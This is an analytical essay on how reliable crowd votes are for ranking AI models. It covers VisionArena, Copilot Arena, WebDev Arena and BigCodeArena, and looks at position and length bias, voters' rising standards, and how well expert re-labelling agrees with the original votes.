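Under the independent-error model, with ties excluded, VisionArena's experts would be right about 87% of the time and its users about 80%. The experts agreed with each other five points more often than they agreed with users, but that gap is small for a sample of 100, so this check does not establish that the experts were better. The experts also disagreed with each other on nearly a quarter of the pairs, which suggests that most of the disagreement between users and experts would remain if experts replaced the users.

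Counting ties lowers agreement by 15 to 18 points in every row. This is partly because people guessing among three labels agree less often than people guessing between two, and partly because leaving out ties changes which pairs are compared. In the first part of MT-Bench, the comparison between labellers uses 721 pairs of votes when ties are counted and 479 when they are not. In the third that is left out, at least one person saw no clear winner, so the 81% agreement rate describes the easier pairs.

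Even expert verdicts can be tentative. When an MT-Bench labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of them may have deferred to a well-written argument, but if they were right to change, their first verdicts were often unsettled.

Agreement also depends on how closely matched the models are. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. The same is likely to hold for agreement between people. MT-Bench included models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. This may help explain why its agreement rates are higher than VisionArena's.

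### Length and formatting

Voters tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a report on a much smaller voting site, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Voters may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may have been more complete.

Chatbot Arena's builders introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

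P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ measures how strongly length sways the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens (short pieces of text) count for less when the answers are long. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02, while for 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. If γ were 1 and the models equally strong, the 40-token answer would win 58% of the time, and the 520-token answer would win barely more than half the time.

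A program estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes, so the scores describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Li and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the same way, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later introduced a similar control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive.

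The influence of style varies with the task. In VisionArena, the coefficient for length was 0.46 for captions and 0.36 for creative writing, but only 0.20 for coding and 0.19 for homework. Chou and colleagues suspect that most models can describe a picture adequately, so voters judge the presentation instead. Consistent with this, users called both answers bad in 11% of captioning battles and 31% of homework battles. When the researchers controlled for style, InternVL and Reka Flash, which wrote unusually long answers, dropped in most categories. Some companies may have trained their models to write in the way that wins votes, a form of overfitting that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also warns about.

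Length isn't always the strongest feature. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient was 0.29 for list items and 0.22 for bold text, against 0.17 for length. Such comparisons need care, because *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that many of the links between features and votes overlap. An answer with many lists is often also long, so an analysis that leaves out one feature may credit its effect to another. The paper analyses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a voting site backed by the French government, and measures readability, vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length and formatting.

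Statistical control also cannot separate a bias from a justified preference, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. Explaining its reasoning step by step makes a model's answer longer and may also make it more accurate. Style control would then remove some of the credit for that accuracy. It can also remove too little of the effect of length. In RSI Arena, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and still 0.72 afterwards. Either the better models happened to write more, or the adjustment missed part of the effect. A proper test would show people the same content at different lengths, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials.

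Arena still uses style control, but not everywhere. In August 2025 it found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it removed style control from its search leaderboard while it investigated. A company should probably leave the effect of style in if it wants to know which answers its customers will like. If it wants to know which model reasons better, it should take the effect out, but it should not assume that the adjusted score measures correctness.

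### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, such as dated releases from OpenAI and models with published weights. If people judge the same two models differently a few months later, the cause should be the voters, their prompts or the site.

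The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for the rising share of "both are bad" votes. The share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts with a single exchange, so harder questions were not the whole explanation. Among voters who stayed for at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise did not come only from more critical users joining the site. It also persisted within the periods between changes to the voting page. Newcomers' first votes were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" with each later month of arrival, presumably because they had become used to better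 AI elsewhere.

The models on the site improved greatly during this period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so voters' expectations had roughly kept up with the models.

Choices between A and B were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with a 95% interval of about two points in each direction for the change over the whole period. The share had fallen during 2023, when the site had fewer votes and a small set of early models, so the evidence for stability is weaker for that year. Rankings depend mainly on choices between A and B, which protects them from most of the drift. However, the share of votes that were decisive fell by about two points a month in 2024, so the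 site needs more votes in total to collect the same number of decisive ones.

Comparisons of acceptability across time are much less safe. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of an unchanged model's battles in January 2024. Such rejections rose by 1.91 percentage points a month that year, so the figure would be about 26% in July. A newer model with a figure of 20% in July would look worse than the old model did in January, even though the old model would do worse in July. Chen and colleagues found that rejections rose significantly for 17 of 18 frequently judged models, so someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

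Their remedy is to keep some unchanged models on the site as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from battles that did not involve it, then subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The study identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. The data contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters demanded more or merely noticed more faults. The votes end in August 2024, and standards may have risen at a different rate since then.

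Drift can also distort expert checks. Someone who re-labels a 2023 battle in 2026 has used much better models since then and may call both answers bad where the original voter was satisfied. The two labels would then disagree even though neither person made a mistake. Researchers who re-label old votes should therefore compare the choices between A and B separately from the verdicts on whether either answer was good enough.

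## Copilot Arena: votes cast while writing code, and engineers' second opinion

Copilot Arena moved voting from a public website into developers' code editors. Developers vote while working, on code they intend to use, so lack of skill or interest is a less likely source of error than among Chatbot Arena's visitors. But a busy developer may not really compare the two outputs, and another developer who took more care might choose differently.

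### A vote in one keystroke

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. When a developer pauses for half a second, the extension sends the surrounding code to two AI models and asks each for a completion, a short piece of code to insert at the cursor. It waits for both models to finish, then shows the completions one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one. A developer who wants neither keeps typing. The extension counts each insertion as a vote for the model that wrote the code, and only then reveals the models' names.

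In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, about seven per user. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, so these are low-effort labels, even though skilled people gave them. By April 2025, Chi and colleagues had more than 25,000 votes and had used the extension to evaluate unreleased models from Mistral AI and Inception Labs.

Developers who vote this way know what the code is for and have a reason to choose well, because the chosen completion goes into their own file. The tasks are also more typical of everyday programming than those in most coding tests. Only 18% involved designing algorithms, the main task in such tests, and in 65% of cases the model had to fill a gap in existing code.

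But a developer who inserts a completion hasn't necessarily judged it to be better, and may only want a rough draft, most of which is deleted a minute later. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions could track how long accepted code survives. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar measure for the company's own assistant, the number of accepted characters that developers keep.

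### Which completions receive a vote

The great majority of completions receive no vote. Chi and colleagues report 4.5 million suggestions, nearly 400 for every vote. An early report by Arena, which hosts the rankings, gives about 10,000 votes and "over 100K completions", a far higher rate of voting. The two reports probably count completions differently. Completions appear automatically whenever a developer pauses, so many probably arrived when the developer was thinking about something else.

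Speed affects which completions receive votes. The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely users were to accept either completion, and the slower model determined the delay for both. Chi and colleagues therefore paired fast models more often, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, but kept enough randomness to cover all the combinations. As a result, the votes overrepresent fast pairs and moments when a developer was willing to wait.

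This selection doesn't directly favour the faster model in a pair, because both completions appear together. It could still affect the ranking if some models do better in the situations missing from the votes. The models' relative strength seems to depend on the task. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with algorithm problems, 31% of the win rates between models differed by more than about 17 percentage points. Chance probably accounts for some of this, since the algorithm problems supplied only about 50 votes per pair of models on average. Chi and colleagues do not show whether slow completions were more common for some tasks than for others, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

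The votes also leave out cases where both completions were useless. A Chatbot Arena voter can click "both are bad", but a Copilot Arena user just keeps typing. The ranking therefore shows which model developers choose when at least one completion is worth inserting. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the completions help people finish their work.

### The pull of the top position

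Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. The order was random, so the top completions were no better on average than the bottom ones, and the preference must come mostly from position.

Chi and colleagues considered whether people were pressing Tab by reflex, since it takes one key and Shift-Tab takes two. They concluded that the choice was not automatic, because users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion. Users took 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of more careful comparison.

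Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but it doesn't show that anyone read both completions. The time is measured from when the completions appear, so it includes noticing them and perhaps finishing a thought. A developer could easily spend the rest on the top completion alone. Half of the votes for the top completion took less than six seconds, and the median doesn't show how quick the fastest were.

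Another of the researchers' analyses, which measured how similar the two completions in each pair were, supports this doubt. When users chose the bottom completion, they took longer if the two were more alike, as people looking for the difference would. When users chose the top one, there was no such trend, and Chi and colleagues infer that users did not deliberate longer in these cases. The evidence fits better with many users reading the top completion and accepting it as good enough than with the researchers' view, stated elsewhere in the paper, that the overall median of 7 seconds is a sign that users considered both.

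Some of these votes may be hidden ties. The extension had no button for a tie, so a developer who found two completions equally good had good reason to press the easier key, and the extension recorded that as a preference. Ties could be common, since on MT-Bench at least one labeller saw no clear winner in about a third of comparisons. The voting data don't show whether a developer saw no difference between the completions or never looked at them.

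### What the bias costs

The cost depends on how the position influences the vote. Suppose that some votes go to the top completion by default, whatever it contains, while the rest are unbiased. Because the order is random, the unbiased votes split evenly between top and bottom. If d is the share of defaults, then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86, which gives d = 0.72.

On this account, 72% of votes are defaults. Now suppose that model A wins 70% of the unbiased votes against model B. A is on top half the time, so it also receives half of the defaults. Its recorded win rate is

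0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.556, or 55.6%.

A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 5.6, or 0.28 times its true size. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/0.28², or 13, times as many votes, so the 11,604 votes would carry about as much information as 910 unbiased ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, so that is equivalent to about 20 unbiased votes per pair.

Position may instead tip a judgement without replacing it. A slightly better completion at the bottom would then lose, but a much better one could still win. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this with a constant, c, which favours whichever model is on top. When A is on top, the formula becomes

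P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c))

When A is at the bottom, c is subtracted instead of added. c shifts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces this method to Davidson and Beaver, who used it in 1977 for effects such as home advantage in sport and playing white in chess.

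If the top position gets 86% of the votes when two models are equally strong, c is about 1.82. A model with a true win rate of 70% then wins 93.5% of the time on top and 27.5% at the bottom, for an average of 60.5%. Its recorded lead is about half its true lead, so detecting it takes about four times as many votes. The table shows how both accounts change the recorded win rate.

| True win rate | Recorded, if 72% of votes are defaults | Recorded, if position adds a constant |
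|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| 70% | 55.6% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 78.8% |

Figures from Arena's early report allow a rough test of both accounts. In that report, users chose the top completion 82% of the time. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23.4% of votes when it was at the bottom, compared with 12.8% for Google's smaller Gemini Flash. When each model was on top, their shares were almost the same, at 86.7% and 85%.

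If the bias came from defaults, Sonnet's 10.6-point lead at the bottom should also appear at the top, where it would win 95.6% of the time. If position added a constant, Sonnet should win about 92% of the time there. Its actual win rate at the top is well below both figures, so neither account fits this pair of models. Copilot Arena called the result surprising and did not explain it. Perhaps developers accept any adequate completion at the top and switch only when the bottom one is clearly better. Most of the information about quality would then be in the votes for the bottom completion.

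Showing the models in random order keeps the bias from favouring any of them, but each vote still carries less information than it would without the bias. Some of that information is recoverable because the extension records which model was on top, but Chi and colleagues' ranking formula has no term for position. If the effect of position is a constant, adding a term for it would reduce the number of votes needed to separate two closely matched models from about 4.3 times the unbiased number to about 2.1 times. It would also stop the bias from shrinking the gaps between the models' scores.

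Even without the term, the votes were enough to separate the strongest models from the weakest. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led, with Mistral's Codestral close behind. Five models followed with overlapping confidence intervals, and Qwen-2.5-Coder and GPT-4o mini came last. Chi and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes, so they already reflect the random error that position adds. Telling the models in the middle apart would require many more votes or a better way of collecting them.

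### Agreement with other rankings

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with five others, using Spearman's correlation. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes and 0.48 with its votes on all subjects. It was 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with three static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems that a computer marks by running tests. Chi and colleagues think human votes probably capture qualities that the benchmarks miss.

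The correlations are too imprecise to show this, because Copilot Arena shares only eight or nine models with each of the other rankings. With nine models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.62 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. A single model can also have a large effect on a correlation. Qwen-2.5-Coder, for example, ranked ninth on Copilot Arena but six to eight places higher on the static benchmarks. Chi and colleagues suspect that such small models were trained too heavily on the short Python problems common in benchmarks.

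Even a precise correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes would not test Copilot Arena's votes against considered judgement, because Chatbot Arena's votes are also quick choices, made by other people about other requests. The two sites could agree because both groups of voters recognise good code, or because both have the same bias, such as a preference for longer outputs. When Chi and colleagues added length to their formula, they found that longer completions received more votes.

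The benchmarks check more carefully than the votes whether code works, but they use different tasks. A low correlation between the two could mean that the votes are poor, that the benchmark problems don't resemble everyday programming, or that developers value things that tests don't measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* quotes Wayne Chi, one of the extension's creators, as saying that the top two models were also favourites among developers in online communities. This is reassuring about the top of the ranking, but nobody in those communities had examined the completions that users voted on. A proper check requires other software developers to judge the same pairs.

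### Three engineers look again

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) provides a small check of this kind. The paper mainly tests how well AI judges predict developers' choices, using a method called TRACE. Its data are about 500 pairs from each of three settings: Copilot Arena's completions, coding questions from Chatbot Arena, and edits. For an edit, a developer highlights some code, types an instruction such as "fix this" and chooses between two revised versions. The edit votes came from the same extension as the completions. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users.

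Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs from each setting and wrote detailed explanations of the preferences. Mittal and colleagues report how often the majority verdict, apparently that of these three engineers, matched the original user's choice:

| Setting | Matches | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 25 of 30 | 83.3% | about 66% to 93% |
| Edits | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | about 49% to 81% |
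| Chats | 21 of 30 | 70.0% | about 52% to 83% |

The intervals are wide, and the one for edits includes 50%, the level expected from guessing. The differences between the three settings could easily be due to chance. Across all three, the majority matched the user on 66 of 90 pairs, or 73%, with an interval of about 63% to 81%. That is close to the 72% agreement between users and experts on VisionArena when ties are excluded. Voters working in their own editor on their own code do not seem to agree with careful outsiders much more often than VisionArena users do, although a sample of 90 pairs is too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

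The figure for completions probably overstates how reliable Copilot Arena's votes are. Mittal and colleagues kept only votes for the completion in the second position, meaning the bottom one, because users who accepted the top one may never have looked at the alternative. This is a sensible way to find deliberate choices, but it excludes the 86% of votes that went to the top. If 72% of all votes were defaults, the engineers would agree with those only half the time. Combining them with deliberate votes that match the engineers 83.3% of the time gives

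0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.833 = 0.593, or about 59%.

This estimate depends on the default account, which did not fit the early data well. Still, agreement across all the votes is probably below 83.3%.

The filter also meant that the user's choice was always the second completion. If the engineers saw the pairs in their original order, a bias towards the second position would have raised their agreement with users, and a bias towards the first would have lowered it. Shuffling the pairs would prevent this, but Mittal and colleagues do not say what order the engineers saw them in.

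Three annotators also filtered the chat pairs, keeping only conversations with enough context for a meaningful judgement. Mittal and colleagues excluded ties in all three settings, including this one. Agreement may well be lower than 70% on ordinary coding chats, many of which are vaguer or have more evenly matched responses.

### Who is right when they disagree

The engineers had to explain the preferences, which should have made them look more closely at the code, but the original users knew what they were trying to build. If an engineer prefers a more general function and the user wanted a quick fix for a script they would run once, the user's choice may be the better one.

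Missing context is probably a serious problem for edits. In Arena's early data, the median instruction was 34 characters long, and some users just pasted in an error message. To build EDIT-Bench, Chi and colleagues asked five experienced programmers to write tests that reflected what users wanted, and to drop any request that was still too ambiguous after they had seen the file, the highlighted code and the cursor position. This produced tests for 109 of about 470 promising requests. Ambiguity explains only some of the losses, because some code is hard to test for practical reasons, but it shows how hard it can be for a skilled outsider to work out what a developer meant.

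The independent-error model also estimates the users' accuracy. If the engineers' majority were always right, users would be right 66.7% of the time on edits. If the majority were right 90% of the time, the estimate for users would rise to about 71%, because some of the disagreements would be the engineers' mistakes. For chats, the estimates are 70% and 75%. All of these are only a rough guide, because the intervals around the agreement rates are wide.

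AI judges agreed with the users less often than the engineers did. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and showed each pair in both orders. Many judges changed their verdict when the order was reversed, so position bias affects AI judges as well as people. If we count only the verdicts that stayed the same, the best judge in each setting matched users on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chats. The engineers' lead is small in chats and larger in the other two settings, but their figures come from only 30 pairs per setting. The low figures for edits suggest that the votes are noisy, that the outputs are hard to judge without knowing what the user wanted, or both.

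### What developers valued

Mittal and colleagues also studied which qualities predicted users' choices. For each setting, an AI model helped draw up ten criteria, partly from the engineers' written explanations. Another model marked which output in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each criterion counted in the users' choices and in the AI judges' choices. The main results are differences between these estimates, so they show what developers valued more or less than the judges did, rather than what developers valued most.

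In completions, developers gave more weight than the judges did to explicit, clear code, and less to whether the code matched the intended behaviour and logic. They also tended to give clarity more weight in edits, though one judge valued it more than they did. In chats, developers put less weight on explanations of the code and more on detail specific to their problem.

In one pair, the task was to calculate, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than it was that day. One completion set the first day's answer separately and started its loop on the second day, while the other handled every day in the loop. The developer chose the completion with the separate first step, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict preferred the other.

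Longer completions won more votes, but in an early analysis of about 3,000 votes on edits, Arena found that people tended to prefer shorter responses. Arena cautions that this may be because the models that write shorter edits are better. A preference for longer responses on a general chat site therefore may not carry over to every kind of coding work.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers value clarity because they know things the judges cannot see, such as their team's conventions. Developers may also favour clarity because they vote quickly. They can recognise a descriptive variable name at a glance, but finding a mistake in the logic may require working through the code or running it. A hurried developer could therefore reward clarity and miss a bug, even if they would care more about the bug after finding it.

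The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shows which qualities went with the choices, not whether the chosen code worked. Chi and colleagues built EDIT-Bench's tests to score AI models, but for some of the edits, running the tests on the original pairs would show how often developers had picked a broken edit over a working one.

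## WebDev Arena: votes on web pages, re-judged by experts

The engineers who reviewed Copilot Arena's votes often had to guess what a developer was trying to build. Web pages are easier for an outsider to judge, because anyone can open both versions and try them. WebDev Arena, a site from the team behind Chatbot Arena, collects votes on pairs of web pages. When two experts re-labelled some of these pairs, they disagreed with the voters mostly about whether either page was better.

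### The votes and the filter

In *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a site where a user types a request such as "Build a game of chess" and two anonymous models each write a small web application. The user tries both and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both bad". Model A received 36.6% of the votes and Model B 37%, so there is no sign of the strong position bias found on Copilot Arena. Ties made up 7.8% of votes, about half the share on Chatbot Arena. Another 18% were for "both bad", often because the code did not compile or relied on a missing library.

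These voters probably had less inside knowledge than Copilot Arena's developers. Half of the requests were no longer than 11 tokens. The five most common requests, which the site offered as samples, account for about 16,000 of 103,096 votes, and someone who clicks on a sample probably has no particular page in mind. However, the ranking hardly changed when Vichare and colleagues removed repeated requests.

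In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the votes to build a test of AI judges. They started from a public set of 10,501 requests, each with two web pages and a user's vote. Removing exact repeats left 6,730. They then used an AI model to screen out requests that were unsafe or unclear, or that called for too simple an interaction, which left 2,460. Based on the scoring examples they gave the model, a chess game would be interactive enough to pass, but a site for selling chocolate bars would not. Finally, they ran every page and dropped pairs in which either page failed to load, which left 1,713 pairs, about one in six of the original set.

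The filter could raise or lower agreement. It keeps clear requests, which should make it easier for people to agree, but it also removes pairs in which one page works and the other is blank, and those are the easiest to judge.

### Re-labelling 100 pairs

Two experts used the live pages for 100 pairs and labelled each pair again. Both had backgrounds in computer science and software engineering, so their labels represent software developers' judgement here, but they also co-wrote *WebDevJudge* and helped to design the benchmark. The table shows how often they matched the original votes and each other. The last two rows come from a later trial on 50 pairs, in which they had a rubric, a list of things to check.

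| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Users with experts | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts with each other | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts with each other, rubrics written by hand | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Third annotator, rubrics written by an AI model | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Excluding ties, the experts agreed with each other 14 points more often than they agreed with users. Under the independent-error model, the experts would be right about 95% of the time and the users about 80%. The estimate for users assumes that the experts make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two colleagues on the same project. If the experts were right only 87% of the time, like those in the VisionArena check, the estimate for users would be 87% too. The sample is also only 100 pairs, so the 95% intervals around 53% and 65% extend more than nine points either way, and the figures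 that exclude ties are based on fewer pairs.

### How much of the disagreement was about ties

The table's figures put an upper limit on how often people picked opposite winners. The experts gave the same label to 65 of 100 pairs, so they named the same winner on at most 65. If the figure without ties covers the pairs on which neither called a tie, they named the same winner on 91.3% of those pairs and opposite winners on 8.7%. They therefore picked opposite winners on at most six pairs, and in the other 29 or more of their 35 disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other did not. The same calculation for users and experts gives at most 15 opposite verdicts among 47 disagreements, so at least two thirds of those disagreements were about whether there was a winner.

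Such disputes can arise even when people agree on how much better one page is. Suppose two experts both rate one page two points higher on a ten-point scale. One calls any difference below one point a tie, and the other any difference below three. The first will choose the higher-rated page and the second will call a tie, although neither has misjudged the pages.

The "both bad" button adds another threshold, and Li and colleagues object that users set it differently. They also object that the label can hide the fact that one flawed page is clearly better than the other. For example, a user who wanted a working chess game may reject two broken ones, while an expert who compares them picks the better one.

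A report on these votes could therefore correctly give either 53% or 77% as its headline figure. The higher figure leaves out at least 32 of every 100 pairs, and these are likely to be the closest ones. A third figure is useful for sites with no tie button, such as Copilot Arena. If users and experts had been forced to choose on the missing pairs and had agreed on half of them by chance, their overall agreement would be at most 69%.

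Chance explains only part of the gap between agreement with and without ties. If everyone called ties about a quarter of the time, as the site's voters did, chance agreement would be 34% with ties and 50% without. The experts' kappa, which corrects for chance, would still fall from 0.83 without ties to 0.47 with them.

Removing the tie button does not make close pairs easier to judge. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers chose between two designs for the same app screen and agreed only 62.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.25. Agreement was highest on forms, at 72%, and little better than chance on some other screens, such as login pages. When the designers also had to rate how strong their preference was, agreement fell to 38.6%, partly because they had different thresholds for a strong preference. The 91.3% in *WebDevJudge* is not good evidence of how often experts usually agree, because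 it comes from two colleagues and excludes the pairs that either of them found too close.

### What a tie tells an evaluator

Ranking formulas usually count a tie as half a win for each model, which assumes the two are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on votes about text, web search and images, of which 30 to 40% were ties. They predicted each vote in order from the models' current ratings, then updated the ratings. Ignoring ties in the updates made the predictions 0.5 to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating formula. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

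Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy requests and on requests with a highly objective answer. They were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. A tie is therefore better evidence about the request than about the models, and an evaluator who only wants a ranking has good reason to ignore it. This may not hold for web pages, where many ties come from broken code.

An evaluator checking whether quick votes match careful judgement should keep the ties, because a tie is also a verdict. Someone deciding whether to pay more for one model may need to know how often experts find two pages equally good.

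### How a rubric tree works

Li and colleagues tried to raise agreement with rubric trees. A rubric tree breaks a request into smaller and smaller requirements until each can be answered with yes or no. Every tree has three main branches. For the request "build a book review page", some of the tests could be:

| Branch | Example of a test | Average number of tests per tree |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: what the page is for | Is this a page for book reviews? | 3.6 |
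| Static: what is on the page | Does the review form have a field for the book's rating? | 15.6 |
| Dynamic: what the page does | Can the user type a review into the text box? | 10.6 |

An expert opens both pages and works through the tests. The share of passed tests in each branch shows where a page falls short, and combining the branches gives an overall score. A page doesn't have to match a test's exact wording to pass it. If the tree asks for a row of stars labelled "Demonstration", a row labelled "Presentation" that does the same job passes.

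The experts could depart from the score. Under their guidelines, they were to judge from actual use, put working functions before looks unless the request was about design, and fall back on the tree when a decision was hard. They also had to name a winner whenever they saw an important difference.

With rubrics written by hand, the experts' agreement rose from 65.0% to 92.0% when ties were included, but only from 91.3% to 95.5% when they were excluded. At 92.0%, the experts disagreed on four of 50 pairs. Disagreements about whether a pair was tied therefore fell from at least 29 in 100 pairs to at most 8 in 100. The change in how often experts chose opposite winners is too small to interpret, since it could come from one or two pairs.

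The trial doesn't show that the trees produced the gain. The experts had already practised on the earlier pairs, and if the guideline against unnecessary ties was in force by then, it could have resolved many of the disagreements without the trees. A better test would give one group the guidelines alone and another the guidelines with the trees.

Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, not counting research, so Li and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the trees for the full benchmark. The benchmark has 654 pairs, 17% of them ties. The experts agreed on 89.7% of a sample.

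### Whether rubrics narrow the question

One objection is that rubrics produce agreement by replacing the question of which page is better. Two people who check pages against the same 30 requirements will agree more often than two people who simply choose the better page, even if the requirements are badly chosen. A request of a dozen words does not contain 30 requirements, so whoever writes the rubric tree has to supply most of them. Li and colleagues found that the AI model's trees were sometimes too specific or too broad when the request was general.

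The weights involve a choice as well. When AI judges scored pages with the trees, Li and colleagues gave the intention, static and dynamic branches weights of 1, 3 and 2. Suppose that page A has everything the tree asks for, but half of its functions fail. Page B works perfectly but lacks a third of the visible elements. Their scores are

A: (1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × ½) / 6 = 0.83

B: (1 × 1 + 3 × ⅔ + 2 × 1) / 6 = 0.83

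The pages tie, but with equal weights B would win by 0.89 to 0.83. Two experts who used the same set of weights would agree perfectly, whichever set it was, so their agreement would not show which set is closer to what users want.

People without a rubric also apply criteria, but each person applies different ones and nobody can inspect them. A rubric makes the criteria explicit, so a model developer who thinks function should count for more can change its weight, and a reader can see what the label means. A rubric therefore helps when labellers and developers judge for different purposes.

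The evidence favours the reply on choosing a winner. The experts nearly always picked the same winner before they had rubrics, so the rubrics could have changed few of those verdicts. Results from AI judges also suggest that the trees did not determine the answers. On pairs with a winner, Li and colleagues compared eight AI judges using the trees with the same judges using a general rating scale. With the trees, three judges agreed more with the experts' labels and five agreed less. However, AI judges that only read the code may be bad at applying the tests.

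The objection is stronger for ties, where the rubrics and guidelines seem to have worked mainly by giving the experts a common threshold. That is useful if a developer has chosen the threshold for a reason, but it does not show whether users would notice the difference. Li and colleagues do not report whether the labels made with rubrics matched the original votes any better, which would have been a simple check.

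### Letting voters run the code

Some faults in a web page show up only when someone uses it. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 502 small tasks, such as editing a quiz question, for a set of generated pages. People then tried each task and could not complete 223. In about 80 cases, the relevant part was on the page but did not work, a fault that a picture of the page would not show.

Judges that see only images do poorly for the same reason. GPT-4.1 matched 60.6% of the expert labels when given screenshots and 69.6% when given the code. *PerceptUI* (2026), which presents an AI model for judging interfaces, also finds low agreement on these pairs for all image-only judges. It suggests that some preferences depend on how a page behaves.

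*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site built on the idea that people need to run code before they can judge it. The site runs both models' programs and shows the results together once both have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage. Users can click through the results, edit the code and run it again. Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had been run.

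Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, then re-labelled 470 of these conversations without seeing the original votes. They had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes per comparison. One matched the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.72. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67.

These rates look far better than 53% and 65%, but the treatment of ties probably explains most of the difference. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind the first pair of figures:

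(0.804 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.50

Chance agreement would be 50% with two labels, but closer to a third if ties were a common third label. A chance level of 50% therefore suggests that Zhuo and colleagues left ties out, and the figures to compare are the 77.4% and 91.3% from *WebDevJudge*.

On that basis, the three agreement rates imply that BigCodeArena's votes were right about 91% of the time. That is between the two experts' rates of 87% and 94%, and above the roughly 80% for WebDev Arena's users. Running the code cannot explain this gap by itself, because WebDev Arena's users could also try the pages. The voters may have differed. BigCodeArena's included 15 recruited volunteers, most with a master's degree or a doctorate, who were given detailed guidelines and asked to explain their choices where possible.

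BigCodeArena has only indirect evidence of what running the code adds to people's judgement, because it did not have them vote on the same pairs with and without running it. Of 15 AI judges, 13 predicted the votes better when they were also given the results of running the code, and the best score rose from 59.7% to 66.2%. This shows that voters responded to what they saw on the screen, but not that they chose better, since an attractive but faulty page would also influence them.

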